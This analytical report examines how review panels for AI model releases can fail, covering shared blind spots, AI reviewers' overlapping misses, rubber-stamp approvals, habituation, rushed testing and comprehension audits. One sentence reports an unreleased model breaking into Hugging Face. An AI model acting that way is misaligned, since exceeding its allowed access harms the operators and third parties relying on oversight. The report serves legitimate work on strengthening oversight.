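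The same reasoning can lead a reviewer to withhold an objection. Suppose one of five reviewers sees a warning sign that turns up in 30% of defective releases and 5% of sound ones. The chance that the release is defective rises from 5% to 24%. But the reviewer's objection matters only if the other four approve, since otherwise someone else has blocked the release. If they all approve, the chance of a defect is only about 8.5%, even with the warning sign. A reviewer who would block a release at a 20% chance of a defect but not at 10% therefore doesn't object.

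If every reviewer reasoned this way, nobody would object. The other four approvals would then carry no information, so each reviewer would again have a reason to speak up. In the model, reviewers end up voicing their doubts some of the time.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put people in groups of three or six, gave each person a private clue, and varied whether the group needed a majority or a unanimous vote and whether members could talk first. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of people whose own clue pointed to innocence still voted for the equivalent of conviction. The theory that predicts such votes explained individual choices well but was worse at predicting group decisions, so it doesn't show that letting one objection block a decision fails.

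Discussion before the vote should help, because a reviewer can mention a warning sign without having to block the release. But *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that the unanimity rule "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". A release gate has an advantage over a jury if an objection pauses the release and makes the other reviewers look again. The objection can then change the outcome by changing their minds, so a reviewer has less reason to stay silent.

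### Shared blind spots

The jury theorem and the 83% figure both assume that reviewers make errors independently, but reviewers of the same release may miss the same problem for several reasons. They read the same evidence file, so if a test wasn't run, none of them has its result. They may also have similar training or rely on the same forecast of what the model can do. OpenAI underestimated the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, and five reviewers relying on that estimate would probably have provided little more protection than one.

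Suppose 40% of defects are invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer catches 30% of all defects, which is half of the visible ones. Five reviewers then catch 0.6 × (1 - 0.5^5) of all defects, or 58%, and adding more reviewers can't raise that above 60%.

| Reviewers | Defects caught if independent | Defects caught with a 40% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
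| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | just under 60% |

After the first few people, a panel gains more from a reviewer who looks at different things than from another who is good at the same things. A sixth reviewer of the same kind raises the share of defects the panel catches from 58% to 59%. A sixth reviewer who catches 30% of all defects, including 30% of those the others cannot see, raises it to 71%. Even one who catches only 10% of the defects the others can see and 10% of those they cannot would raise it to 62%.

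Even a partial blind spot shared by all reviewers reduces the benefit of adding more of them. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting any given defect in one half of the defects and a 10% chance in the other half, each catches 30% on average. Five such reviewers working independently catch 69% between them, compared with 83% if every defect had a 30% chance of being spotted by each reviewer.

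A shared blind spot makes majority rule more effective. When none of the reviewers can see 40% of defects, a majority of five stops 30% of defective releases, up from 16%, because each reviewer is more likely to see the remaining defects. That is still no better than one reviewer who can block alone.

Engineers have the same problem with repeated tests. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that checks whether a number is prime, as some encryption systems require. Each run rejects a non-prime at least 75% of the time, so the probability that one passes 64 runs should be at most 1 in 2^128. But a single memory error that makes the program accept every number is more than 2^80 times as likely over a month. Repeating the check on the same faulty machine doesn't reduce this risk, while error-correcting memory nearly removes it. For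 a release gate, the equivalent would be running the missing test.

### What a second reviewer adds

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured how much reviewers' findings overlap, though for scientific papers rather than AI releases. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The researchers used a language model to compare criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper, counting two as a match if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. The model agreed with human labels on 92.7% of a test set, and the researchers corrected their overlap estimates for its errors.

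On average, one human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points that another had raised. If reviewers worked independently and every point were equally easy to spot, that share would estimate a reviewer's chance of spotting any given point. So the 30% in the examples is plausible, at least for this kind of work. The real chance is probably lower, because some points are easier to spot than others and both reviewers tend to find the easy ones. Many of the criticisms were also matters of judgment rather than defects.

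These numbers support adding a second human reviewer, since about three quarters of what one person raised was missing from the other's review. Reviewers can also disagree on the verdict. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. One committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. A release gate should be more consistent than this, because conferences have to draw a line through many borderline papers, but its verdict may still depend a good deal on who is on the panel.

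A second reviewer can also make the first less careful, because each can count on the other. If reviewers judge independently and any one of them can block a release, two still catch more problems than one unless knowing about each other cuts each person's detection rate from 30% to below about 16%. For five reviewers, the break-even rate is about 7%. A company can lose this advantage by letting the second reviewer read the first one's conclusion before forming a view, because the second may then simply repeat it.

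### Panels of AI reviewers

The AI reviewers in the same study were good individually, but their criticisms overlapped more than the human reviewers' did. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, none of which is still its developer's newest model. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. When the researchers paired criticisms from two AI reviewers, 20.9% of the pairs matched, compared with 3.4% for two humans.

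Part of that sixfold gap comes from the setup, which capped AI reviews at five points. They averaged 4.2 points, while human reviews averaged 8.8. Shorter lists have fewer possible pairs, so the same number of matches gives a higher percentage. The average lengths imply very roughly 3.7 matching pairs between two AI reviews and 2.6 between two human ones. By that estimate, most of one AI reviewer's points still had a counterpart in another's, compared with about a quarter for humans.

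The study also found that AI reviewers tended to miss the same points. One AI reviewer covered 26.9% of the points that humans had raised. Three independent reviewers at that rate would have covered 61%, but the three AI reviewers together covered 46.3%. The blind-spot formula reproduces both observed figures if none of the three models could find about half of the human points. For the human points that the scientists rated highest, coverage rose from 36.3% with one AI reviewer to 59.2% with three, which corresponds to a blind spot of about 35%.

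Two figures can't confirm a formula with two unknowns, and the five-point cap may have kept the models from listing everything they noticed. But given these figures, a 40% blind spot looks like a moderate assumption, even for models from three different companies.

A panel that mixes human and AI reviewers looks better. About 26% of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and 82% of those were correct. Human and AI reviewers matched only 5.1% of the time when paired, so replacing one person on a human panel with an AI reviewer reduced its diversity only slightly. The AI reviewers also did work that people skip. One expert was impressed that an AI reviewer had read a paper's source code, which the expert rarely did because it took too long.

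The weakness the scientists mentioned most often was ignorance of a field's conventions. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details that physicists normally keep within CERN. In a release review, a model with this weakness might raise concerns that any specialist would know to dismiss. If the model had a vote under a one-objection rule, those concerns could block releases needlessly.

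Anthropic already has Claude review its misalignment assessment. A model is a useful extra reader when the evidence runs to hundreds of pages, but replacing five human reviewers with five AI ones would probably give a company much less than five reviewers' worth of scrutiny. The risk of missing a problem is greater if the reviewing model comes from the same developer as the model under review and shares its faults.

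### What unanimous approvals show

Now suppose a panel of five approves every release unanimously. An outsider initially puts the chance that the panel is a rubber stamp, whose members always approve, at 10%. Genuine reviewers would each approve 95% of the time. A genuine panel would be unanimous about 77% of the time, so one unanimous vote is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. But a genuine panel would be unanimous twenty times in a row only about 0.6% of the time. After twenty such votes, the chance that the panel is a rubber stamp rises from 10% to about 95%.

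The conclusion depends on the assumptions that each genuine reviewer approves 95% of the time and that reviewers decide independently. If genuine reviewers would each approve 99% of the time, because earlier tests catch most problems, the same twenty votes raise the chance that the panel is rubber-stamping only to 23%. If members settle their differences before voting, so that a genuine panel is unanimous 95% of the time, the chance rises to 24%. A company could defend a perfect approval record with either explanation.

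Outsiders also need to see the individual votes. A genuine panel that decides by majority would approve almost every release, so if the company announces only the outcome, twenty approvals would move the outsider's estimate from 10% to just 10.2%.

Unanimous approval of a release may become less reassuring as the number of reviewers grows. Gunn and colleagues studied this problem in police line-ups. In their example, a witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are biased, for instance because the suspect stands out, and each witness then picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks below 95% after three unanimous witnesses, then falls. Witnesses at a fair line-up make mistakes, so a long run of agreement is more typical of a biased one.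 Even if only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The same thing happens at a release gate with a 10% chance of being a rubber stamp. With the reviewers from the earlier table and no blind spot, five unanimous approvals lower the chance of a defect from 5% to 1.6%. Twelve lower it to 1.0%, the lowest this gate can reach. Thirty lower it only to 1.8%, because thirty genuine reviewers would rarely all approve even a sound release, so unanimity makes a rubber stamp more likely. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but they suggest that more approvals eventually stop adding reassurance.

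The Sanhedrin, an ancient court, seems to have acted on this idea. Under Talmudic law, it tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. Gunn and colleagues found that this rule is statistically sound under reasonable parameters, but they caution that the judges were not fully independent because they talked to each other.

Dewan, a political scientist, explains the same rule differently. Gunn and colleagues treat the hidden failure as an accident, but in Dewan's model someone powerful who wants a conviction may have captured the court, and a captured court convicts unanimously whatever the evidence. A lone dissent makes a conviction more credible because it shows that the judges were free to disagree. The model gives no similar reason to suspect a unanimous acquittal. At an AI company, commercial pressure usually favors launching,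 so by the same logic a unanimous approval deserves more suspicion than a unanimous refusal.

Dewan's argument works for a panel of 23 but not for a panel of five. On the same assumptions as before, the chance of a defect is 1.6% after five approvals and 8.5% after four approvals and one objection. On a small panel, then, an objection is evidence of a defect, even if it also makes the panel more credible. With 23 reviewers, the chance of a defect is 1.4% after 23 approvals but only 0.04% after 22 approvals and one objection.

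Requiring at least one objection to every release would be the wrong response. Dewan shows that because the Sanhedrin's rule freed a defendant whom every judge voted to convict, a judge who wanted a conviction had a reason to dissent at the last moment. A company that required an objection could appoint someone to object on cue, and outsiders would learn nothing from the objection.

### Minimum numbers in law

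In American research on human subjects, the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires each ethics board, or institutional review board, to have at least five members "with varying backgrounds to promote complete and adequate review". The stated reason has more to do with what people of similar backgrounds might miss than with the number of members.

Except in expedited reviews, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a meeting attended by a majority of members, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. A majority of those present must then approve the study. A board of five can therefore meet with three members and approve a study on two votes, even if the nonscientist objects. If each member independently spotted 30% of serious problems, a board of three that needed two objections to refuse a study would stop only 22% of those problems.

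Real boards discuss studies before voting, so they may do better than this, and many are larger. Each committee at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences has substantially more than five members, according to the university's *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*. A meeting needs one more than half of the members, but the chair doesn't have to be there. On a 20-member board, that would mean 11 people present and 6 votes to approve. It would be more useful for AI companies to copy the attendance rule than the number five. For instance, they could make a release decision invalid unless someone from outside the model's development team takes part.

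The EU AI Act sets a minimum of two people for acting on certain outputs of an AI system, not for releasing one. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 14*, an organization using remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. *Recital 73* justifies this rule by the significant consequences an incorrect match can have for a person.

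The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These areas include many of the settings in which a false match would do the most harm. The rule will take effect on December 2, 2027, under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

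Both people must confirm the match, so either can block it. Two independent checkers who each catch 30% of false matches would together catch 51%. But a false match from a face recognition system is likely to be a lookalike, so a face that fools the first checker may well fool the second.

Much also depends on what "separately" means. The recital allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system, and suggests that automatic logs could be enough to record both checks. A log can show that two people confirmed a match without showing that either of them looked at it carefully. If it includes times, it could at least reveal a second confirmation made too quickly to be a real check.

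## How review time and workload affect scrutiny

Whether a ten-minute approval was too quick depends on how much the approver had to read. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, is 212 pages long. Reading it once at two to three minutes a page takes 7 to 11 hours. A system card is a public document, but it is a reasonable stand-in for the internal evidence file, which may well be longer because it can include raw results.

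| Time per reviewer | Pages read | Share of the file | Chance of catching a defect visible on one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10–15 | 5–7% | 1–2% |
| 2 hours | 40–60 | 19–28% | 6–8% |
| 8 hours | 160–212 | 75–100% | 23–30% |
| 11 hours | 212 | 100% | 30% |

The last column assumes that the reviewer picks pages at random and has a 30% chance of spotting the defect if they read the page it is on. Real reviewers would do better by starting with the summary and the main results. But a reviewer with half an hour has to trust that the summary matches the results, that the tests ran properly, and that nothing in the other 200 or so pages would change the conclusion.

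Five people could divide the file between them and finish in about an hour and a half to two hours each. Each page would have only one reader, so the panel would catch 30% of these defects, the same as one person who read everything. If all five read the whole file independently, they would catch 83%, but the reading would take 35 to 53 hours in total. That is very little compared with the effort of building a frontier model. The harder problem is probably finding those hours between the end of testing and the launch date, when the reviewers also have other jobs.

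A short final meeting can still be enough if the reviewers have been following the tests for weeks.

### Approval rates rise with experience

Review time also matters less if reviewers become less careful as they get used to approving. The best recent evidence is Yu and colleagues' study of AI-written code, which covers 11,429 reviews by 400 reviewers over about seven months, on public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Each reviewer had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from AI agents, and the median was 17.

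Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The share of reviews in which they asked for revisions fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot's 241 reviewers (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). It rose 3.8 points for Devin's reviewers and 1.8 for Codex's, and fell 1.4 for Cursor's, but those three changes could be due to chance. Just over half of all reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so.

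Yu and colleagues tried several ways to distinguish habituation from justified trust in the agents' code. The typical change did not get smaller, so reviewers weren't simply getting easier cases. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Approval was also more closely correlated with the number of agent changes a person had reviewed than with the date. If better software were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more.

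Yu and colleagues base their main argument for habituation on the number of comments reviewers wrote. Reviewers whose approval rates rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with stable approval rates wrote about as many as before. The researchers reason that people whose trust was justified would approve more often but keep inspecting as thoroughly.

This evidence is suggestive but limited, because comments don't directly measure how closely reviewers look. Reviewers have less to write about when the code is better, and reviews that end in approval usually need fewer comments anyway. Inspecting less can also be reasonable when reviewers' trust is justified. Some reviewers may have learned to give the agents better-suited tasks, which would improve the code as their experience grew.

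The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests probably spent most of the extra time waiting in a queue. If a log recorded only when each pull request was opened and when it was reviewed, the later reviews would look more than three times as thorough.

### The same attention spread over more code

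*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares comments across a much larger group of open-source AI projects in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those in the nine months to June 2026. The data cover 224 organizations and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and 46% for other changes. Some of the other changes probably contained AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect. The share of these other changes that got a formal human review stayed at about 80%, so anyone who checked only whether a review had taken place would have missed the decline in comments.

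Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Multiplying 2.83 by 0.46 gives about 1.3, so each contributor's code may have drawn slightly more comments in total than before. This estimate is very rough because the two figures come from different groups and AI tends to write longer code. But it suggests that reviewers mostly spread a similar amount of attention over nearly three times as much code, rather than losing interest.

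Release committees face a version of this problem if AI lets a company produce more models, tests and longer evidence files without adding reviewers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine failures in systems of AI agents, including oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

### When AI drafts the evidence file

AI can save reviewers time by summarizing results and drafting the risk analysis, but a well-written draft may persuade them to stop checking. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested a similar risk in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They had 228 evaluators make 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals submitted to a global health competition. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation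 with written reasons.

Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to make the decision the AI recommended. When the AI also gave written reasons, they followed it more often but made no better decisions than with the recommendations alone. In an earlier draft of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reasons made evaluators follow the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on objective ones. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts.

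The researchers' conclusions changed slightly between versions. In the 2025 conference paper, both forms of AI help outperformed human-only screening. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which recommendations improved decisions only when given without reasons. In that version, the reasons made people particularly likely to reject proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

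Other experiments found smaller effects. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written explanations made people rely somewhat more on the AI without changing their accuracy much. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge, but did not significantly change how often they accepted the AI's advice.

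A release decision involves objective questions, such as whether a model scored above a threshold, and questions of judgment, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Reviewers can check the score, but the question of risk is the kind on which written reasons had the most influence in the competition study. An AI-drafted file that argues for launch could therefore be most persuasive on the question that reviewers are there to answer. However, the AI's influence in that study was strongest when it advised rejection, so the effect may differ in size when an AI advises approval.

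There is some evidence that engaged readers defer less to AI recommendations. In the earlier draft, evaluators who clicked around more after the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when it had given reasons. Perhaps the reasons gave them something specific to check, or perhaps people who already disagreed looked harder. To make use of the first possibility, a company could show reviewers the test results, have them write down a provisional judgment, and then give them the AI's argument.

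Better AI may make careful checking rarer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI becomes harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a thorough check takes $100 worth of effort and always catches a failure, and the reviewer earns a bonus only for catching one. The bonus has to be $2,000 to make checking worthwhile if one case in 20 contains a failure, and $100,000 if one in 1,000 does.

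### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The health insurer Cigna is an extreme example of how high volume can weaken human review. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims when the treatment was not on an approved list for the diagnosis. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

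At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, so even a conscientious doctor could not have reviewed them all individually.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. In court it called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

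Patients sued Cigna, and in 2025 a federal judge in California, Dale Drozd, let part of their case proceed. The health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed other claims, including those of three plaintiffs whose cases, according to Cigna, had not gone through the algorithm. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

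In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, the two sides in the case proposed October 29 as the deadline for the patients to ask the court to certify a class action. The trial is scheduled for November 30, 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut.

Drozd's reasoning depended on the wording of the plans, which assigned the judgment to a doctor. A court could presumably enforce more under a release framework that requires an executive to evaluate the evidence than under one that requires only the executive's approval.

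### Shorter testing and automated review at AI companies

Reported time pressure at AI companies mostly concerns testing rather than the final decision. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

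Both reports rely heavily on unnamed insiders and describe models that are now old. OpenAI's reply is also partly convincing, because automated tests can run more checks in a day than people can in a week. But automation does less to speed up trials with human participants or red teaming by outside specialists who are still learning how a model behaves.

When testing is short, the evidence file contains less, and reviewers can't find a problem that nobody had time to uncover. A fixed launch date also shortens the review if testing overruns, because review comes last. If a company schedules 25 days of testing and five of review, a four-day overrun in testing leaves reviewers with one day.

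Meta has gone further and automated many of the reviews themselves. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, which cover matters such as privacy and harm to young users. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for novel and complex ones. According to NPR, though, the documents showed Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety.

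Meta was carrying out the plan by October 2025. Business Insider reported that the company cut jobs in its risk organization that month and told staff that automated checks had replaced much of the manual work. The reviews cover product changes across Meta's apps and are separate from the release process in its *Frontier AI Framework*.

### Sorting releases by risk

Meta's stated reason for automating reviews is sensible, since reviewers who skip trivial cases have more time for dangerous ones. Whether this catches more defects depends on how well the company tells the two apart.

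Suppose 1,000 releases a year include 50 defective ones, and reviewers have 1,000 hours in total. Suppose also that a one-hour review catches 15% of defects and a ten-hour review catches 60%. If every release gets one hour, reviewers catch between seven and eight defective releases. If they instead spend ten hours on each of the 100 releases that look riskiest, the result depends on how many of the defective ones are in that group:

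| Defective releases sent to human reviewers | Defective releases caught |
|---|---|
| 10% (random sorting) | 3 |
| 25% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 80% | 24 |

So sorting is worthwhile here if it sends more than a quarter of the defective releases to human reviewers, which is two and a half times the share that random selection would send. It is more valuable if it is especially good at finding the releases that could do the most harm.

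Sorting releases by risk is vulnerable when it relies on a questionnaire filled in by the team that wants to launch. A company can check the sorting by having people fully review a random sample of supposedly low-risk releases. If 5% of those releases are misclassified and reviewers recognize every one they see, they have a 90% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 45. A company with only a dozen model launches a year could have someone outside the development team check every classification.

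### Limits on workload and rotation

Workload limits work best when set in hours rather than cases. A reviewer with eight hours a week for reviews can read most or all of one file the size of the Opus 4.6 card. If three such files arrive in the same week, each gets 2 hours and 40 minutes, enough time to read between a quarter and two fifths of it. With a limit of one file a week, the company would have to find more reviewers, delay two of the releases, or admit that it was approving them without a full reading.

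The Cigna case shows why a company might resist a limit on approvals per person. The former executive who developed its system told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. A limit also tempts companies to reclassify releases as minor, so it needs the same checks as sorting. But an auditor can easily verify compliance by counting the approvals beside each person's name.

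Rotating reviewers is meant to prevent habituation. Yu and colleagues suggest limiting the share of AI-written code that any one person reviews. They also suggest rechecking long runs of approvals and showing reviewers how their approval rates have changed, alongside data on later defects. They did not test any of these measures.

The case for rotating reviewers frequently at release gates is fairly weak. The median reviewer in the study had done 17 reviews, which would take almost a year and a half at a gate with monthly launches. Nobody knows whether reviewers would habituate more slowly at that pace. A new reviewer may not know which results are unusual, and in a small field qualified replacements may be scarce. Replacing a third of the panel each year would bring in people who are not yet used to approving while keeping most of the experience. A long run of approvals proves little on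 its own, but it should prompt someone to reread a few of the files.

### Minimum review periods

The reading-time example suggests a rough minimum review period. A reviewer who can spare a quarter of a 40-hour week has ten hours, so a full reading takes about a week, not counting questions and further tests. A company might therefore require five working days for a major release and fewer for a minor one. The period would have to start when the evidence file was complete, and restart if important results arrived late. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, with a full review soon afterward.

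The main objection to a mandatory wait is that reviewers can spend it doing nothing. The coding study gives this some support, since reviewers took longer to respond as they approved more and commented less. A company could delay releases by a week without making them safer, and still have a record that makes the review look careful.

How much a minimum review period helps depends on why reviewers skim. Suppose half of a company's reviewers would read the whole file if they had time, and the other half never would. Based on the figures in the first table, giving everyone a week would raise the average reviewer's chance of catching a single-page defect from about 2% to about 16%. If none of them would read the whole file, the chance would stay at about 2%. A minimum period also makes it easier for a conscientious reviewer to refuse to sign on the evening before a launch, because they can cite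 the rule as the reason for the delay.

The time a document stays open is an unreliable measure of active reading, because the reader may be doing something else. Asking for written comments is better, although a reviewer could have an AI write them. Companies could also plant known faults in the file to test whether reviewers notice problems, and ask reviewers to explain the evidence to check that they understand it.

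### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues designed a procedure for the second kind of test. They intend it for people who direct AI-assisted research and accept its results, but a company could adapt it for release reviewers.

Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the team responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. In a session of perhaps ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defense, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results were. Team members can use AI to find and display material but not to analyze it or answer questions. Someone on the team must be able to answer on each important point, but nobody has to know everything or explain how a neural network works internally beyond what the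 field understands.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, according to what the team understood when it approved the work. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. To encourage honesty, the company doesn't count the results against anyone in performance reviews.

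A company could audit a sample of its projects instead of all of them. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit and auditors choose at random, nine audits have at least a 90% chance of finding a failure, and 17 have a 99% chance. If only 5% would fail, reaching 90% takes 45 audits, so auditors would need to look for warning signs such as unusually few review comments.

For a release gate, the auditor could ask each approver to say, without AI notes, which results came closest to changing the decision, which tests the company skipped, and what would have to be true for the safeguards to fail. An approver who had spent half an hour with the summary would probably struggle to answer. Expecting such questions might lead approvers to read more carefully even when no audit took place. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked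 more and relied less on automation.

No AI company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, apart from setup. The pilot would have no power to stop a release, and its first aim would be to see whether two auditors grade the same meeting alike. If it found no gaps, it could not show whether staff understood their work well or the audit was bad at exposing ignorance. Even a reliable audit would be of limited use at a release gate, because an approver can understand a serious problem and still not object to the launch.

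## Why reviewers hold back objections and how to draw them out

A reviewer who spots a defect and keeps quiet adds nothing to a release gate. If each of five independent reviewers has a 30% chance of spotting a defect but reports what they spot only two thirds of the time, the chance that anyone raises it falls from 83% to 67%. Reviewers may stay silent because they don't want to contradict everyone else, because it doesn't occur to them to mention something only they know, because they reasonably conclude that earlier speakers were right, or because objecting could have bad consequences for them.

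Most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies of students and from other industries. It shows that people hold back objections, but not how often reviewers at AI companies do.

### Going along with the group

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked groups of male students to pick which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one student in each group were working for the experimenter, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The 123 real subjects went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, compared with an error rate of under 1% for people who do the task alone. About a quarter of the subjects never gave in.

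Subjects gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time when one person contradicted them, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. Larger majorities, of up to 15 people, made little further difference. A single ally who gave the right answers cut errors to about a quarter of their previous level, but when the ally switched to the majority halfway through, subjects gave in about as often as if they had never had one. Even a dissenter who picked a worse line than the majority reduced errors to 9%. By analogy, even a mistaken objection in a release meeting could make it easier for others to object.

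Asch's basic conformity result has held up fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. They cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications that found an average error rate of 25%. There are exceptions, such as a British replication in 1980 that found almost no conformity, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*.

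Some psychologists think the usual retelling of Asch's experiments is too gloomy. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* points out that his subjects contradicted a unanimous majority about two thirds of the time. Even so, a one-in-three chance that a reviewer stays silent is serious if no one else has seen the defect.

Release reviewers could conform less than these students because they can explain their reasons and have a professional duty to speak up. But they could also conform more, because they have to keep working with the people they contradict, and it is much easier to doubt your own judgment about an AI model than about the length of a line.

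### Facts that only one person knows

Suppose three reviewers all know two reassuring facts about a model, and each also knows one worrying fact that the others don't. Each sees two reasons to release it and one reason not to, so all three lean toward release. But together they know three reasons against and only two in favor. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know.

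Groups are bad at bringing out what only one member knows, partly because a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. If each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three members of a group comes up 78% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact known to only one. In a group of five, the shared fact comes up 92% of the time, while the unshared one stays at 40%.

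In the original experiment, which Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When everyone had all the information, 83% of groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that no one could see that candidate's full strengths, a setup called a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this type and found that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Because researchers design these tasks so that the shared facts are misleading, the figure doesn't show how often groups face this problem in ordinary work.

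Paying people to get the answer right doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Lightle, Kagel and Arkes's experiment (*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*), groups with money at stake still found the best option less often than they would have by guessing. Imperfect memory appears to be part of the explanation, which is a reason to keep the evidence file open during a release meeting.

An evidence file should help by giving every reviewer the same facts. But if a test kept crashing and the report contains only the final score, only the person who ran the test will know about the crashes. Dividing a long file among panel members to save time also creates the conditions for a hidden profile, because only one person reads each part. Teams with more varied members tend to share less information, too, even though varied reviewers are the best protection against shared blind spots.

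### Following earlier speakers for good reasons

Reviewers can also stay silent because they are reasoning correctly. Suppose 5% of releases at a gate are defective, and each reviewer sees a warning sign in 30% of defective releases and 5% of sound ones. The reviewers speak in turn and say only whether they approve. Each objects if the chance of a defect, given everything they know, is at least 15%. The table shows what happens when a reviewer sees the warning sign and everyone before them has approved.

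| Speaker | Earlier approvals | Chance of a defect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 24.0% | Objects |
| Second | 1 | 18.9% | Objects |
| Third | 2 | 14.6% | Approves |

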